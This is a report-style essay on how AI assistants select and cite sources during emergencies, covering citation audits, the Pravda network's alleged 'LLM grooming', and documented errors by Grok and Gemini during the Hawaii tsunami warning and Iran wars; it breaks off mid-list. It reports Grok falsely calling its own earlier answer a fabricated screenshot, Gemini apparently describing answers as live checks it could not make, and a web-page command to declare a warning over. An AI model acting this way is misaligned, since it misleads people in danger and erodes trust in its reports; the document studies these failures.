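In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real queries on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. They ran it through Pangram, a program trained to tell human writing from AI writing, which classed 3,056 pages (about 16%) as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

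Answers about the environment cited the most AI-written pages, 1,633, but they also cited the most pages overall. The share of cited sources that were AI-written was highest for health, at 16.3%, compared with 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics.

These figures are only as good as the detector. Pangram flagged none of 200 human texts from before 2022 and caught all 200 texts that the researchers generated with recent models. It did worse on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-written, missing 31.4% of them. If it missed the same share of the cited pages, the true figure would be higher:

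16% ÷ (1 − 0.314) ≈ 23%

This correction is rough because the researchers could not confirm that AI had written all 105 articles. False alarms probably matter less. Even a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, about the highest plausible rate given no false alarms in 200 texts, would account for fewer than 300 of the flagged pages.

A detector also doesn't measure whether a page is accurate. Some of the flagged pages were on US government sites, and the researchers could not say whether those pages were good or bad. They also checked 200 flagged pages for a notice of AI use and found none.

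Most AI-written pages came from sites that the assistants rarely cited. The 25 most cited sites supplied 23.8% of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. Favoring well-known sites would therefore remove most AI-written pages, but also many small official ones.

Government sites received a third of the citations that went to those top 25, but roughly two-fifths of that third went to PubMed Central, a US government archive of research papers that the researchers counted as a government site. An assistant that cites a government address may therefore be citing a journal article rather than official advice.

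The queries were also general. The political and health queries came from a collection of conversations with AI search tools in spring 2025, and the environmental ones from people who used a climate chatbot in 2023. The researchers left out weather questions because these did not fit their definition of an environmental query. One of the queries closest to a crisis was whether children should get their second measles vaccine early during an outbreak. The audit can't show what assistants cite in the first hour of a fire, when there may be few human-written pages to choose from.

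About 9% of the answers cited nothing, including roughly one in nine health answers. An assistant that answers without searching depends on what its model learned in training, which can't include an emergency that began an hour ago.

### Citing a page and drawing on it

An assistant may cite a page that supports very little of its answer. Suppose an assistant gives a Marlbeck resident ten statements about the fire and cites three pages. The regional newspaper's story supports eight of the statements, a Wikipedia article on chlorine supports six, and the fire department's notice supports one. The average page supports 50% of the statements, so the notice is 40 percentage points below average, but a count of citations would give all three pages equal weight.

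Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, made this comparison on a large scale. They took 11,000 real Google searches on eleven topics and collected answers from several systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search and Google's AI Overviews. For a sample of 1,100 searches per system, a language model split each answer into single factual statements. A second model then estimated how likely each cited page was to support each statement. The table shows how far some kinds of page fell above or below the average for the pages cited beside them, in percentage points:

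| Kind of cited page | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 |

Government and institutional sites made up about 7 to 9% of the citations in both systems and of ordinary Google results. The answers reflected government pages less than the other pages they cited, but counting citations would not have shown this.

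The government shortfall is small relative to the average, since a typical page supported about half of an answer's statements. The results for short and negative pages look more worrying for emergency agencies, because warnings are usually short and negative. But the length effect comes partly from the method, which scores each page by its best-matching passage and so favors long pages, which have more passages. When Huang and colleagues averaged across passages instead, on a smaller sample, the shortfall for short pages almost disappeared. If government pages tend to be short, some of their shortfall may have the same cause.

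The method also measures whether a page supports an answer, which doesn't establish that the model used the page. If the newspaper repeats the fire department's instructions, both pages get credit for them. A model may write something from memory that a cited page happens to confirm. The measure doesn't show whether a page deserved more weight either, since a government page might only repeat what the others said. That would be harmless for most of these searches, which date from about 2018. But in Marlbeck the official notice may contain the only reliable statement about which streets to leave, and an answer that omits it would fail however many times it cited the department.

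GPT-4o-mini also used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", when it could search the web, which made its answers sound more certain. Some of this drop may be justified, because a model that has found the answer has less reason to hedge. But the more certain tone is a risk with early official advice, which is often provisional and deliberately worded that way.

### How credible the cited sources are

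Another way to audit assistants is to rate the sites they cite. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined. The claims covered health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters in various countries. The researchers worded each claim six ways, some the way a person checking it might and some the way a believer might. They rated the cited sites mainly with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, and left out unrated sites.

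| Assistant | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Sources per answer | Answers citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

The first two columns don't add up to 100% because some sources, such as social media, fall in between. Low-credibility sources were rare everywhere, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited so many pages that about one answer in seven included a disinformation site. A long list of sources can make an answer look thorough even though it raises the chance of including a bad one.

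When GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode, 85.8% of the sources it cited were credible, compared with 69.8% otherwise. It switched automatically, in only 58 of 600 conversations, so differences in the questions may explain part of the gap.

The assistants did worst on local claims. Credible sources supported between 53% and 67% of the factual statements in their answers, depending on the assistant, compared with 81% to 87% for health. Local outlets may lack ratings, which would explain some of the gap, and reliable pages on local matters are also harder to find. Both problems would affect Marlbeck. Its regional newspaper could report the fire accurately and still not count as a credible source in a system that relies on a list of rated outlets.

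Vykopal and colleagues counted government websites as credible, which is more appropriate for a flood than for a war. Reputable news outlets also make mistakes. In *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard's monthly test of chatbots, six of eleven chatbots repeated as fact a false story from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran (Talbot and Olson, 2025). The story was that flight data showed China had sent cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au, which NewsGuard scored 75 and 100 out of 100 for reliability, had both spread it.

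A filter based on reputation would therefore have let the story through. The best sources were the flight-tracking service and the airline, which had posted a denial on its website. Neither is a news outlet, but both had information on where the planes had gone.

### The broadcasters' test of news answers

Checking whether an assistant reported a page correctly takes a person who knows the story, because website ratings don't measure this. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organized such a check with the BBC and published it in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to 30 news questions in 14 languages. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025.

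The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Each assistant had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers.

Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to it, and 42% of its answers had no direct link to any page. Each test question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster. Ordinary users seldom phrase questions that way, so Gemini's sourcing rate may differ in everyday use.

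In other cases, the cited pages did not contain the claims they were meant to support, which the Finnish broadcaster Yle called "ceremonial citations". When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Perplexity how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, the assistant listed 19 web addresses but referred to only three of them in its answer. Li and Aral found that people tend to trust an answer more when it has links, so a padded list could do real harm.

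The earthquake question had some of the worst results in the test. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of the answers had significant problems, although the earthquake had happened two months earlier. Death tolls rise for weeks after a disaster, and Yle found that assistants often combined articles from different dates. One Copilot answer to the BBC cited a 2006 article for the claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was underway in Oxford. In Marlbeck, an assistant could likewise combine the 3:10 notice with the 4:00 extension and report an evacuation zone that the fire department never announced.

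Treating a lack of information as a denial could be especially dangerous before an official page exists. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's site and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. An assistant that made the same mistake at half past two could tell Marlbeck's residents that the fire department reports no toxic smoke, when the department had not published anything yet.

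Assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in a smaller BBC test six months earlier.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Part of the drop may come from differences in method, and the first round used paid versions of some assistants. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, because they were judging how AI companies treated their own work, and the EBU (2025) used the results to press regulators to enforce existing laws. This is a reason for caution about borderline ratings, but not about plain errors such as naming the wrong pope. The figures describe assistants as they were in mid-2025, so it would help to continue the research on a rolling basis, which the EBU was looking for ways to do at the time.

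### The dispute over the Pravda network

The audits so far treat citations of bad sources as accidents, but some researchers think the Pravda network is trying to get cited. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, and one of those in English had about 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably publishing for AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

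Mass-published articles could influence a chatbot in two ways. A developer might train the model on them, so that it learns their claims, or the chatbot's search might retrieve them when someone asks a question. Citations can reveal retrieval but give almost no evidence about training.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argues that the network has succeeded in spreading false claims through AI chatbots. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a prompt meant to elicit misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.6% of 450 answers, refuted it in 48.2% and gave no real answer in the rest. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

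Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, relied on obscure ones, and grouped answers that endorsed a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's scoring rules do count an answer as misinformation when it repeats the claim with only a warning to be cautious.

On April 22, 2025, researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard, and three covered well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five closely matched details found only in the network's stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

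Chatbots supported a false claim in 5% of the 416 answers and cited the network in 34 of them, or 8%. Only four answers used the network's pages to support a false claim, but about ten others presented the pages as one side of "conflicting reports". All 34 answers were to the ten narrower questions, not the three about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids were the likelier cause, because the network's pages surfaced when hardly anyone else had covered the subject.

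A third test, by ISD, used more ordinary questions. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, asked four chatbots about subjects such as peace talks and Ukrainian refugees in five languages. Across the three tests, the network's pages appeared less often as the questions moved away from its own stories:

| Test | Questions | Answers | Answers that cited the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims the network had spread | 450 | 56 (12%) |
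| Alyukov and colleagues | Ten narrow claims and three well-known ones | 416 | 34 (8%) |
| Maristany de las Casas | General subjects in the war | 300 | 2 at most (under 1%) |

NewsGuard's design can show that chatbots will repeat the network's claims when someone asks about them. It can't show how often ordinary users would see those claims, or that mass publication caused the chatbots to repeat them. The network mostly copies other sources, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claim elsewhere. A fairer test would have included similar false claims that the network had not spread.

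Alyukov and colleagues compared narrow claims with well-known ones, so their design can show that coverage matters. But the test was small and ran on a single day. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 answers that cited the network, so part of the result may reflect how Copilot searched.

Maristany de las Casas found a problem that neither side had emphasized. Russian state media and other sources tied to the Russian state appeared in 18% of the answers, even though the Pravda network barely appeared. The rate was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for those that demanded material to support a pro-Russian view. For general questions about the war, established state outlets seem to matter more than a network of copycat sites.

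The two explanations are partly compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles will have pages on many obscure subjects, including some that nobody else has covered, so its volume may let it fill the voids. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes disinformation working this way, with fringe sites repeating specific terms. It is still unclear whether the network's pages would appear as often if it published a tenth as much. None of the three tests varied the volume, although laboratory tests that did found that synthetic pages took over the results.

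Alyukov and colleagues reassure readers that the problem arises only when someone asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. That reassurance is fair for most conversations about the war in Ukraine, but it is less comforting in an emergency, because nearly everyone in Marlbeck is asking a specific question about a subject nobody has covered.

The two sides also favor different remedies. Developers can block the network's sites, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing them, along with outlets under EU sanctions, from a model's training data. Some developers therefore take the risk from training data seriously, but the removal doesn't show that the articles would have changed the model. NewsGuard doubts that blocking is enough, since the network keeps adding new addresses and the original sources remain.

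Blocking would also miss copies on trusted sites. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes. Assistants rely heavily on Wikipedia, so a false claim could reach an answer without any visible link to the network.

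Alyukov and colleagues instead recommend that search engines warn about data voids and work with news organizations to fill them. An emergency agency can't control which sites a developer blocks, but it can publish a page on the subject before someone else does.

### Reliable pages that assistants can't read

A void can also exist only for the assistant. Website owners can tell AI companies not to crawl their sites, and many publishers do so to keep companies from using their work without payment. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite 2025 research that found reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites did. If the regional newspaper near Marlbeck blocks AI crawlers and the two websites that named chlorine don't, an assistant may find only the wrong story, while a person using an ordinary search engine would see all three sites.

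It is hard to tell from outside how often this happens. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources ChatGPT cited in its part of the EBU test were from Wikipedia. The EBU thought this might be because Radio-Canada's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it had no evidence from OpenAI. NRK, however, saw ChatGPT and Perplexity wrongly state that they could not access its coverage, or that it had none, and then list its web addresses among the results.

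Emergency agencies have little reason to block crawlers, since they want their warnings repeated accurately. They may still block them by accident, for example by using a security service that rejects automated visitors by default. A county could check for this before an emergency by asking several assistants about a page it has just published.

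## AI assistants' errors in live emergencies

Auditors choose their questions in advance and can check the answers at leisure, but in a live emergency the questions come from worried people and the right answer may change within hours. Most of the evidence about how AI assistants perform in emergencies comes from case reports, in which someone noticed a wrong answer, saved it and published it. One of the best-documented cases concerns a tsunami warning in the Pacific.

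### Hawaii's tsunami warning

On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, almost six hours before the first waves could reach Hawaii. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's (2025) bulletins to the state's emergency managers show which advice applied at each point, and Maui Now (2025) reported how the event ended. All times are Hawaii time.

| Time | Event |
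|---|---|
| 1:25 p.m. | The earthquake strikes. |
| 1:33 p.m. | The center issues a tsunami watch and estimates that waves could arrive at 7:17 p.m. |
| 2:43 p.m. | The center raises the watch to a warning. |
| 3:23 p.m. | Grok later gives this as the time of a cancellation. The center sent Hawaii no bulletin between 2:43 and 3:51. |
| 3:51 p.m. | The center states that the warning continues, and repeats this at 5:10, 6:39, 8:00, 8:25 and 9:27. |
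| 8:09 p.m. | A gauge at Kahului, on Maui, records water 1.74 meters above normal. |
| 10:38 p.m. | The center lowers the warning to an advisory. |
| 11:05 p.m. | Maui officials lift evacuations. |
| 8:58 a.m., July 30 | The advisory ends. |

That evening Grok posted on X that the center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 "after data showed no significant waves" and that Hawaii was safe. *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, a report by the San Francisco news site SFGATE that The Star reprinted, reports that Grok repeatedly and falsely told users the warning had been cancelled. Four minutes after the 3:23 claim, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. These replies were public, and the center's bulletins contradict the false ones.

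The evidence about Google is weaker. Users complained that its AI Overviews had given wrong information about warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic called an overview "dangerously wrong", but had added "+ai" to the search to make it appear, so the example doesn't show what an ordinary searcher would have seen. Google replied that Search updates quickly from new web pages and was now showing a dedicated alert, but did not say whether the overviews had been wrong.

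A third report comes from a Google Gemini user who posted the exchange in a forum thread titled *I'm in an argument with my A.I. engine about the tsunami warning*. Gemini had recommended checking tsunami.gov. When the user reported finding a warning there, Gemini replied that the site's banner showed none and that the user was probably looking at a test message. Later replies called the earthquake a hoax. Gemini confirmed the earthquake and the warnings when another forum member tried the free version, and also when the first user tried a second account. After about an hour, Gemini gave the right answer on the original account, then went back to the wrong one when the user asked what had gone wrong.

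Outsiders can't verify a private conversation like this one. If the account is accurate, one version of Gemini was probably answering without access to current web pages while describing its answers as live checks. That would be worse than admitting it had no access, because the user had found the right page and Gemini's replies gave them reasons to doubt it.

The tsunami passed without major damage, and none of these reports identifies anyone who stayed near the shore because of an assistant's answer. Synthetic content doesn't explain the assistants' errors. Beaty describes AI-made videos of giant waves, some seemingly filmed from airplane windows, that drew millions of views during the alerts, but these exaggerated the danger, whereas Grok falsely said an alert had been cancelled.

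### Three possible causes of the false cancellation

X did not respond to SFGATE, and outsiders can't see which pages Grok retrieved. The surviving notices still make some explanations more likely than others.

A stale page may explain Grok's error. On July 19, ten days earlier, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off the same coast had led to a tsunami watch for Hawaii. According to the Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *Tsunami Watch issued for Hawai‘i; Tsunami Watch cancelled* (2025), the watch lasted from 9:20 to 9:42 p.m. Big Island Video News' *Tsunami Watch For Hawaiʻi Cancelled* (2025) quotes the center's finding that there was "no tsunami threat". The agency, the state and the origin of the earthquake match Grok's answer, but the time does not, and forecasters had cancelled a watch rather than a warning.

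Grok may also have used a notice meant for somewhere else. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) refers readers in Hawaii, American Samoa and Guam to messages written for those places, and readers in Alaska and on the West Coast to a different warning center. One earthquake can therefore produce several official notices with different advice. The National Weather Service's posts on X announcing that an advisory continued for a "reduced area" could be misread as saying the danger was over, but they probably came too late to explain Grok's reply, because their message numbers are in the twenties.

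The third possibility is that the model invented some of the answer. Nobody could have ruled out impacts at 3:23, because the center did not expect the first wave for almost four hours. A deep-ocean sensor had already recorded the tsunami. Cancellation notices normally contain a precise time and a reassuring reading, and a language model could produce both without a source.

Most likely, the cancellation came from the July 19 page and the model added the time and the data, but this is a guess. Grok replied correctly four minutes later, so it was at least able to give accurate information about the event.

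### One video and 312 replies

For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from June 12 to 15, 2025. A language model classed nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation or verification.

The researchers then examined an AI-made video of a bombed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, which had more than 6.8 million views. The person who posted it claimed it was real and challenged others to ask Grok. Users tagged the chatbot 353 times under the post, and it replied 312 times.

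The replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some called the video fabricated, while others said it showed real damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, in some cases citing on-screen text such as "Beirut Airport", although the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Some attributed the damage to a real Houthi missile attack on the airport on May 4, which made the false answer more convincing.

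Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, or 34% including those that confirmed it at another airport. Someone who asked once had about a one in three chance of getting a false confirmation, with no sign that the next person might get the opposite answer.

The note was visible by 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok cited the note in 67 replies that rejected the video, though a few replies still accepted the video. This quick change suggests that Grok made many of its earlier errors because it answered without having found a reliable verdict on the video.

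Drawing on reliable reporting didn't always prevent errors. Grok used reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN when it wrongly identified another AI-made video, of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, as real. The reports of strikes were accurate but could not show that the clip was genuine.

Grok also gave conflicting answers about which accounts were official. It said both that Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military and that it was not. The account had a blue check mark, which now indicates a paid subscription, and its profile labeled it as commentary. In a local emergency, the same error could lead people to mistake any subscriber with a plausible name for the fire department.

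The chatbot was consistent in at least one case, answering in more than 170 replies that it could not verify a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. Reporters at NPR, the US public radio network, tried other assistants. Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said one image did not come from the conflict, but then attributed it to the wrong military operations. Anthropic's Claude gave the safer answer that it could not authenticate the material.

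### The 2026 Iran war

More people used Grok when the next war began. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* found 1.8 million mentions of the chatbot on February 28, 2026, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million. On March 5, X's owner, Elon Musk, encouraged people to use it to check any post.

Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* describes several AI fakes that Grok accepted as real. One showed missiles raining down and hitting without a sound. Another showed supporters of Mojtaba Khamenei gathered around a cardboard cutout of him. Grok sometimes identified this scene as fake and sometimes as real. When asked to read the inscription on a missile in an AI-made image, Grok answered "Death to Israel", although the inscription referred to "Epstein Island victims".

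Grok's errors about real material were at least as serious. It attributed footage of the school strike in Minab to Peshawar, Pakistan, where a school was attacked in 2014, and a photograph of the victims' freshly dug graves to Jakarta. McClure (2026) reported in *A photo of Iran's bombed schoolgirl graveyard went around the world* that Gemini placed the same cemetery in Turkey after the 2023 earthquake. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that researchers had verified the photograph's location. Brookings also found that Grok had flagged videos of Netanyahu as deepfakes, which added to the rumors about his whereabouts.

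The language of a question could change the answer, but the evidence is thin. Factnameh's subtitle mentions a comparison of Persian and English replies, though its worked example compares English with Arabic. In English, Grok described the video of raining missiles as Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, while in Arabic it linked the video to Gaza. Both answers were wrong, and one video can't show how often answers differ between languages or which language gets better ones.

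Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told Factnameh that the chatbot guesses what an image shows partly from the wording of the question. Mahadevan recommended asking narrow questions, such as which text or landmarks are visible, instead of "Is this real?" This advice is sensible, but narrow questions can also fail, as the misread missile inscription shows.

Corrections did not always work as they had in June 2025. After Israeli strikes on Tehran, a genuine video showed fire running along drainage canals beside a city street. RTÉ reports that Grok identified it as a 2017 wildfire in California. Users added moderation notes and posted footage of the California fire, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, asked the chatbot to revise its answer. Grok replied that it had checked again and acknowledged the strikes on Tehran's oil depots, but it kept the wrong location.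 It also said that a fire near Glasgow's Central Station was in Tel Aviv, describing it first as a result of the war and later as a 2024 residential fire.

### Whom to blame for the Texas floods

While rescuers were still searching for missing children after flash floods hit central Texas in July 2025, users asked Grok whom to blame, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Grok answered that President Trump's cuts to weather agencies had impaired forecasts and contributed to inadequate alerts.

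After a backlash, Grok posted that a screenshot of its answer was fabricated. The new reply repeated the figures for the cuts, about 30% of funding and 17% of staff, but concluded that no evidence yet tied the cuts directly to deaths. The second conclusion was more defensible, but the denial made it harder to see that the answer had changed. When asked a few days later whether the staffing cuts had led to the deaths, ChatGPT answered no and cited the fact-checking site PolitiFact and the Associated Press.

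The question of who was to blame was not a crisis query, since the answer would not have told anyone whether to leave a riverbank. No source could have settled it within days, either. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, said that it involved a lot of subjective judgment. A useful answer would have given the reported size of the cuts and said that investigators had not yet established their effect on the warnings.

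Grok did better with a factual rumor from the same floods. It rejected a claim that a cloud-seeding company had caused them.

### Where the errors came from

AI assistants can fail to give people reliable information in an emergency because no reliable source has published it, because they don't retrieve the reliable page, or because they misinterpret the material they have, for example by misreading an image or drawing the wrong conclusion from a good report. Sorting errors into these categories is tentative because only the companies can see what their assistants retrieved.

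| Error | Likely point of failure | Synthetic content involved |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii's warning reported as cancelled | Page not retrieved, or misread | No |
| Tsunami warning called a test | Page not retrieved | No |
| Texas floods blamed on cuts | No settled answer existed | No |
| Fake airport video accepted | No verdict published at first | Yes |
| Fake video of collapsing buildings accepted | Misread | Yes |
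| Fake video of raining missiles accepted | Unclear | Yes |
| Inscription on a fake missile image misreported | Misread | Yes |
| Fake video of Khamenei's supporters sometimes accepted | Unclear | Yes |
| Minab footage and graves placed abroad | No verdict published at first, then unclear | No |
| Netanyahu videos called deepfakes | Unclear | No |
| Glasgow fire placed in Tel Aviv | Page not retrieved, or misread | No |
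| Tehran fire placed in California | Misread | No |
| Old footage from Gaza placed in Tehran | Page not retrieved | No |

Five of the thirteen errors involved synthetic content. A perfect detector of AI images might have prevented six, counting the Netanyahu videos, but it would not have prevented the two tsunami errors. Those two were the most likely to have put someone in danger, and in both cases the agency had published in time.

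A trial by Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, found a similar proportion. From February 2026, its reporters put neutral questions about false claims to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models shortly before publishing each fact-check, and asked again afterward. They identified 39 major errors in five months, 33 in the first round and six in the second. Ten of the first-round errors concern images or videos that Full Fact describes as AI-generated, and another four concern pictures it calls fake or edited without specifying how. AI-generated or AI-edited media were therefore involved in 30% to 42% of the first-round errors.

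Many of the other cases, including the Glasgow fire, involved real footage with a false caption. ChatGPT accepted a video game clip as Israeli missile defense and a scene from an Egyptian television series as war footage. Most of the listed cases were unrelated to emergencies, and Full Fact chose claims that were already circulating, so the proportion applies to the claims it checked, not to everything people ask.

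### Later in 2026, and what companies changed

Some of the later evidence is more favorable. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by ASL19, the organization behind the fact-checker Factnameh, counted how often Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh. Mentions rose from three on February 27 to 147 on the first day of the war and 214 on the next. By the ceasefire on April 8, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, and some of those replies correctly placed the Minab footage that others had placed in Pakistan.

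The count includes only replies that named Factnameh, so it doesn't measure how many others got the same questions wrong. Those replies show that a small organization's work could reach people in languages it doesn't publish in. ASL19 also cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organizations blocked AI crawlers and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

Full Fact also found that every model that had accepted the fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window gave the right answer once the fact-check was online. But two Gemini models kept accepting an AI-made picture of Earth, and Grok corrected one false statement about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

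Assistants can also give poor advice before an emergency begins. Simons (2026), in *Hikers found out the hard way why you shouldn't trust AI*, describes three men whom rescuers brought down from Mount Shasta in California in September 2026 after they got lost overnight. They had planned the hike with Gemini, which reportedly recommended far less food and water than they needed. They had also reached the summit at 7 p.m., hours later than is safe. Because the advice came during planning, the case is weak evidence of how assistants answer during an emergency. There seems to be no comparable record of what assistants answered during Hurricane Isaias in October.

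Companies have described few changes aimed at emergencies. Google pointed to its tsunami alert in Search, which appears beside the AI answer but doesn't correct it. X's suspension of payments for undisclosed AI war videos applied to users' posts, not to Grok's answers. After the tsunami, Grok replied to one critic, "We'll improve accuracy", but a chatbot's reply doesn't commit X to anything, and X did not respond to SFGATE or RTÉ.

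Google and OpenAI objected to Full Fact's method. Full Fact's reporters reached the models through a developer channel, which differs from the products most people use, and OpenAI added that they had sent links to posts instead of the images and videos. Google said that the Gemini versions were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. These are fair objections to treating the trial as a measure of the current apps. But Google retested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it, when the published fact-checks may already have been available to the model.

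### Why case reports give no error rate

Full Fact lists 39 errors but not the total number of answers it collected, so its list can't be used to calculate an error rate. DFRLab gives a total for the airport video, but that was a single post, so the 31% can't be applied to the other 130,000 posts about the war.

Chatbots' correct answers seldom attract attention the way their mistakes do. If Grok had told a thousand people in Hawaii to stay off the beach, none of them would have had a reason to post a screenshot. The Arizona Daily Star notes that chatbots are usually correct when they check facts, and the errors in the table don't contradict that.

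Grok also dominates the record partly because it answers in public, where researchers can collect its replies by the thousand. Conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini are private unless a user shares them, and the Gemini tsunami exchange became known only because one frustrated person posted it. The case reports therefore can't establish that Grok is worse than its competitors in an emergency, although they show that it was bad enough to be dangerous.

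These cases show that assistants can report a warning as cancelled when it is still in force, give opposite answers within a minute, and ignore a correction. To measure how often this happens, researchers could send several assistants the same question every ten minutes during the next tsunami warning, from phones in the affected area, and compare each answer with the bulletin then in force. Hawaii's bulletins carry exact times, so grading would be simple. The test would miss errors in towns like Marlbeck, where nobody may ever compare an assistant's answer with the fire department's page.

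## How an AI assistant should weigh sources in a crisis

An assistant that answers a question during a crisis has to decide how much weight to give each page it finds. The person sees only the finished answer, so that decision largely determines what they learn.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) commits to giving people "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information." The commitment covers its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it, so a hotel's chatbot built on the same model could be limited to questions about check-in times, even during a flood.

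Under the same version, the model should answer factual questions using evidence from reliable sources. Where those sources support several views, it should give each one space in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong its evidence is. Instructions in a retrieved web page have no authority, so the model should ignore a hidden command to announce that a warning is over. It should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a wrong answer could cause physical harm.

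OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That order is sensible, but it treats all confident wrong answers alike. Wrongly telling someone that an evacuation order has ended can be far worse than wrongly telling them it is still in effect.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes matter when a user asks, "Now that the warning is cancelled, can I go back?" and the assistant can't see current warnings. The October version, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values. One is honesty, which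 includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that the highest-level commitments, including the one on safety-critical information, had not changed.

These rules describe how models are intended to behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its working models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec." Even a model that followed the rules perfectly would have to work out which source to trust when a county and twenty websites disagree.

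### Judging a source by the question

Search systems have often graded sources by type, so that a government site outranks a personal one whatever the question. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai et al., 2026) describes how the Chinese search company Baidu has changed this in its AI search. In one example, a user asks how often someone can take ibuprofen. A physician may answer as reliably as Beijing's health commission, but grading by type scores the physician lower.

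Baidu's system keeps a page only if it passes three tests:

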